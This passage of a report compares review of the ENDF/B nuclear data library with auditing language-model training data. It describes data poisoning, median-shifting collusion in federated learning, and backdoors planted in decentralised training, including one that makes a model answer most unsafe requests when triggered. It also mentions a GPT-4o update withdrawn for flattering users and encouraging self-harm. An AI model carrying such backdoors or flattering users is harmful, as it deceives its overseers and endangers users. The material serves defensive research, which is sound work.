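Evaluators then revised the data for uranium-238 and three plutonium isotopes, and their first attempt failed in a similar way. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Release of ENDF/B-VIII.1β1-Based ACE Data Files* records that a team there had processed, verified and validated the first trial version. But when Studsvik, which makes software for power reactors, used that version to simulate fuel as it aged, k was up to 600 pcm lower than with VII.1. Most of the discrepancy came from plutonium-239. Four groups using different software tested the final version, which nearly restores VII.1's performance.

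The repair made predictions worse for experiments with plutonium dissolved in liquid. Matching the data from aged fuel requires more neutrons per fission at low energies, but matching the liquid experiments requires fewer. Across 158 of the liquid experiments, VIII.0 is 4 pcm too low on average, while VIII.1 is 236 pcm too high. Nobre and colleagues call the result a compromise.

### Errors that survived review

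Nobre (2024), in *ENDF Library Update*, reports that a "procedure mishap" in the last stages before the release of ENDF/B-VIII.1 replaced some of the uncertainties for tantalum-181 with the wrong ones. Nobody noticed until after the release. The team expected the error to have little effect and decided to leave the correction for the next version. Nobre's slides also mention "many remaining bugs" in the library.

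Finding an error doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. When VIII.0 came out, nearly 80% of its neutron files had energy-balance errors, meaning the energy going into a reaction did not match the energy coming out. Physicists had reported such errors since the late 1970s. Many of the errors are tiny, and the old files are hard to correct.

Corrections to a data library don't reach all of its users. In *Errata and the Official Data Libraries*, a thread on the forum for the simulation code OpenMC, a user asks which revision of ENDF/B-VIII.0 the official download contains. Users can't tell from the version name alone, but they could if each revision had a published hash.

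The benchmarks are also less independent of the data than they look. Evaluators raised the number of neutrons per fission in plutonium-239 by up to 0.1% over a narrow energy range so that the simulated Jezebel would have a k of exactly 1. They had made a similar adjustment for VIII.0, using an older description of the same experiment. Good agreement with Jezebel therefore partly reflects tuning, much as a model scores well on questions it has trained on. Users have complained that evaluators document many such adjustments poorly.

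That adjustment was worth about 20 pcm, well within the Jezebel measurement's uncertainty of about 130 pcm. A change of that size made in bad faith would probably pass the benchmark. The main protection is that CSEWG's members know one another and a reviewer can ask for the reasons behind a change. Outsiders can read the change logs and the final files, but usually not the data in development or the review discussions, because of who sponsors the work.

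### Wikipedia and Common Crawl

Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and Wikipedia publishes their changes before volunteers and bots check for bad ones. Each article's history shows what changed, when, and which account or address made the edit. This record is more open than ENDF/B's because anyone can read both the edits and the arguments about them.

Wikipedia editors mainly ask whether a reliable published source supports a statement. This works well when they can read the source. From 2012 to 2022, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles on the Chinese Wikipedia about an invented medieval Russian history, including a great silver mine. The articles supported one another and cited obscure or invented Russian works that hardly any reader would check. A novelist looking for story material eventually exposed the hoax. Every edit had been public for years, but nobody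 was responsible for checking them.

A snapshot copies whatever is live, including edits timed so that volunteers won't revert them before the copy is made. Wikimedia also publishes the full edit history, so developers could instead take the latest version of each article that survived for, say, a month. This would remove most short-lived vandalism, though the articles would be slightly out of date. It would not have removed Zhemao's hoaxes, which stayed up for years.

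Common Crawl checks little of what it collects, because its purpose is to archive the web as it is. For each page it records the address, the time and a hash of what the server returned. A developer can use this record to show that a page has not changed since the crawl. The record doesn't identify the author, and it can't show that human visitors saw the same page, since a server can recognise a crawler and send it something else. Comparing the capture with one from a crawler the site does not recognise would expose some of these substitutions.

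A web page's domain can also be a poor guide to who wrote its text. Graf and colleagues use the term "third-party content injection" for text that strangers add to other people's pages. A developer who trusts a newspaper's domain also trusts the comments under its articles, which the editors may never have read. An audit of web data should therefore record both the domain and the part of the page each passage came from.

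### What outsiders find in open training data

The most useful audits of training data have come from people who did not build the dataset. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere examined a rebuilt copy of C4, a large collection of web text that Google had filtered from Common Crawl. They found that Google's patent site supplied more text than any other site, and that some of those patents were machine translations. The collection also contained examples from tests used to evaluate models. A filter that dropped pages containing words from a blocklist had removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups. These problems arose without an attack, and ordinary test scores would not have revealed them.

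Two years later, the journalist Alex Reisner identified more than 170,000 books in Books3, a collection of pirated books within The Pile. Meta had named Books3 as a source for its first Llama model, so he could also show which authors' work Meta had used. An audit of open data can therefore reveal some of what a model was trained on even if its developer never published the dataset, provided the developer has named its sources.

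Newer projects try to prevent such problems at the start. The Common Pile, which a group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2025, contains about eight terabytes of text that its compilers judged to be in the public domain or openly licensed. But an open licence doesn't make text accurate, and the collection includes wikis, forum posts and public code, which strangers can write. Apertus's public list of datasets and versions lets a site owner check whether the project honoured an opt-out. Because Olmo 3's code and data are public, Graf and colleagues could run poisoned comments through its real filters.

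Publication also helps attackers, who can learn which sites a project uses, how it splits text into tokens and which subjects have few pages. They can also test a document against the filters privately before posting it. This doesn't affect a model that has already been released, because its training is over, but it may help them attack the next version if the developer uses the same sources and filters. In a test by Graf and colleagues, a language model gained little from practising against the filters, but a patient human might do better.

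Publishing a dataset probably helps defenders more than attackers, as long as someone inspects it. The abuse images linked from LAION-5B went unreported for over a year. Each file in the ENDF/B nuclear data library has an assigned reviewer, whereas publishing a dataset allows review but doesn't ensure it.

Finding a problem late is especially harmful when people can download the model, because nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

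### Averaging updates from strangers

Hospitals can use federated learning to train a model together without sharing patient records. A coordinator sends every hospital the model's current weights. Each hospital trains on its own records and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the weights. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the result and starts another round. Only the hospital that holds the records can see them, so no one else can check them for poisoned data.

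Suppose ten contributors each propose a change to the same weight. Nine propose 1 and one proposes 100. The mean is (9 × 1 + 100) ÷ 10 = 10.9, so a single contributor has moved the weight almost 11 times as far as the others proposed. The median, which has a breakdown point of one half, stays at 1.

A colluding minority can still shift the median. Honest hospitals send different updates because their patients differ. If seven honest hospitals send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the median is 1.0. If three colluders then all send 1.3, the median rises to 1.15. Their values aren't outliers, since an honest hospital also sent 1.3.

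If this happened in every round, the weight would move 15% too far each time. Honest hospitals would normally pull it back once their own predictions got worse. A backdoor avoids this correction because the honest hospitals have no records containing the trigger, so their predictions stay the same.

In 2019, Gilad Baruch and colleagues halved the accuracy of an image classifier that used robust averaging. They controlled 20% of the contributors and made only changes small enough to fit within the normal spread of contributions. They could also plant backdoors without lowering accuracy.

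In 2022, Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that an attacker would be unlikely to control more than a tiny fraction of the phones in a real system with millions of them. Under that assumption, simple defences that need little computation prevented most of the damage. But they studied attacks that make the whole model worse, so the result is less reassuring about backdoors. It also applies poorly to a group of ten hospitals, where one dishonest member is 10% of the contributors, and to an open network where one person can join under many names.

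Robust averaging can discard valid updates even when everyone is honest. If one hospital treats a rare disease and correctly sends an update of 5, taking the median discards it just as it would an attacker's update. Some systems also encrypt the updates so that the coordinator learns only their sum. This protects patients, but the coordinator can't compute the median from the sum.

### Language models trained over the internet

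Volunteers or companies can pool their computers to train a language model that none of them could train alone. Research on the security of this approach is very new. At least one attack dates from 2024, but *Go With The Flow* (September 2025), which describes a training system that tolerates participants dropping out, still called work on malicious participants "non-existent". *Hail to the Thief* (November 2025), a study of attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning, identified a few test deployments but no active system that paid its participants.

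Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, studied a network in which each participant holds a few layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next. They split a 1-billion-parameter model into four parts and gave the attacker the second. The attacker never saw the training text or the model's answers and couldn't alter the dataset. It prepared a harmful change to its layers in advance and added it gradually while the others trained the model on financial conversations.

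The finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests when they contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. The attack barely affected the model's measured progress in learning finance, so the other participants would have had little reason to suspect it. Safety training afterwards reduced the attack's success rate only to about 60%. The same training removed the change when the attacker had added all of it at the start.

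This small test used one model and one dataset, and Ersoy and colleagues have yet to investigate defences. The attacker also knew exactly how the network had divided the model. But searching the training data would not reveal this attack, because the data was clean. Taking a median would not help either if only one participant holds each part of the model, because there would be no second version to compare it with.

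Comparison is possible when every participant has a complete model. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied participants who fine-tune the same model and exchange adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One attacker's backdoor spread to neighbours that had never trained on a poisoned example, and made their models refuse prompts containing the trigger. On average, the attack worked in 48–63% of tests on those neighbours. When each participant examined incoming adapters before merging them, the rate fell to at most 2.2%, within 0.6 percentage points of the rate achieved by a defender who knew who the attacker was.

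The participants did not need shared test data or knowledge of the trigger, and if one of them missed a backdoor, the others could still catch it. This is encouraging, but an attacker who designs the adapter to pass these checks would be a harder test.

### Asking a model what it has read

If researchers find a poisoned page but a model's training data is secret, they can only test whether the model behaves as though it had trained on that page. This test is called membership inference, and it usually relies on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better if it was trained on that text.

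A model's loss on a text needs a baseline, because some texts are easy to predict. The strongest tests compare the suspect model with many reference models, some trained on the text and some not. Suppose the reference models trained on a page have an average loss of 2.00 on it and the others average 2.15, both with a standard deviation of 0.20. A loss of 2.00 from the suspect model would then be only about 1.3 times as likely if it had trained on the page as if it had not.

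Tests on real language models are about this weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tried one of the best methods on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens from C4. Given a page from the training data and an unseen page, the method scored the training page higher less than 70% of the time in practical settings (an AUC below 0.7), compared with 50% for guessing.

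The invented losses above correspond to an AUC of 0.70. With these losses, an auditor who accepts false alarms on 1% of unseen pages will detect only about 6% of the pages the model trained on. Among 1,000 candidate pages, 100 of them from the training data, the test would flag about six correctly and nine wrongly. One such flag is not enough evidence to accuse a developer, and a negative result is almost no evidence that a page was absent from the training data.

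It is generally harder to test whether a larger model trained on a given text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models train on more data and repeat it less, so each text leaves a fainter trace. Newer methods therefore test whole collections. With an AUC of 0.55, a test on a single page is barely better than chance. But if an auditor compares 1,000 suspect pages with 1,000 similar pages that the model can't have seen, the average scores should differ by about four standard errors if the model trained on the suspect pages.

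A collection test might show whether a developer trained a model on a particular website. But it is hard to find comparison pages that the model wasn't trained on and that are otherwise similar. If the comparison pages are newer, for example, the model may predict them less accurately just because they mention recent events. The test also can't identify which of the site's pages were used for training, and 250 poisoned pages might be a tiny part of the site.

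Fine-tuned models are easier to test, because the dataset is smaller and the original model is often available for comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a method that examines only the places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Suppose a document contains the dose "47 mg" and both models predict "50". If the original model gives 47 a probability of 2% and the fine-tuned model gives it 9%, the fine-tuning data probably had 47 there. Correct predictions are less revealing, since both models tend to give them high probabilities. The method needs no additional training but needs the probability of each token, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model.

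### What web text could borrow from reactor data

The nuclear data library is easier to audit than web text. ENDF/B-VIII.1 has 558 neutron files, few enough for experts to debate each one. Reviewers who spent one minute on each of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's training mix would need about 25,000 years of full-time work. When two evaluators disagree about plutonium, measurements on a metal sphere can rule out some of the answers, but no experiment can establish the right mixture of political opinions for a model's training data.

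The nuclear procedure is still relevant because much of it doesn't depend on benchmark experiments. The test that found the impossible plutonium table needed only arithmetic, and the origins list needed only people willing to write down what they knew.

Reviewers of web text could check sources and rules instead of individual pages. Adding a website, changing a filter or lowering a quality threshold affects millions of documents at once, and even a large project makes few enough of these decisions for people to review them all. A developer could require a second person's approval and keep the discussion with the change, as CSEWG does. Automatic tests could report how many pages each change adds, which subjects they cover and how many come from domains that have recently changed hands. With these reports, a reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing that a filter change had tripled the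 pages about one obscure drug.

Web text also contains many claims that anyone can check, by running a program against tests, verifying a proof or comparing a drug dose with the official label. Developers could use such checks on the subjects where a planted error would do the most harm, and accept that history and politics will need human judgement. Agreement between web pages is a poor substitute for these checks because one person can write all the pages, as Zhemao did with articles that agreed with one another.

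Trial releases would be worth copying too. A project could publish a candidate dataset, train small models on it, and ask several groups with different interests to test them before the expensive run. Variety matters because the people who simulated fresh fuel had little chance of finding the high-burnup fault. For a language model, some testers should wait until after post-training, because the agent backdoor appeared much less often before then. Tests on a small model may still miss a backdoor that only a larger one learns, and no set of testers can try every trigger.

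CSEWG can rely on its reviewers partly because it controls who takes part. That control conflicts with openness, and the web is useful for training because strangers write it. Keeping the data secret would prevent outside audits like those that found the faults in C4 and LAION-5B. A better compromise might be to publish the data, the code and the reasons for each decision, but keep some test questions private until the model is finished. Attackers could then study the filters but couldn't practice against every test, and evaluators couldn't tune the data to pass the private ones, as they did with Jezebel.
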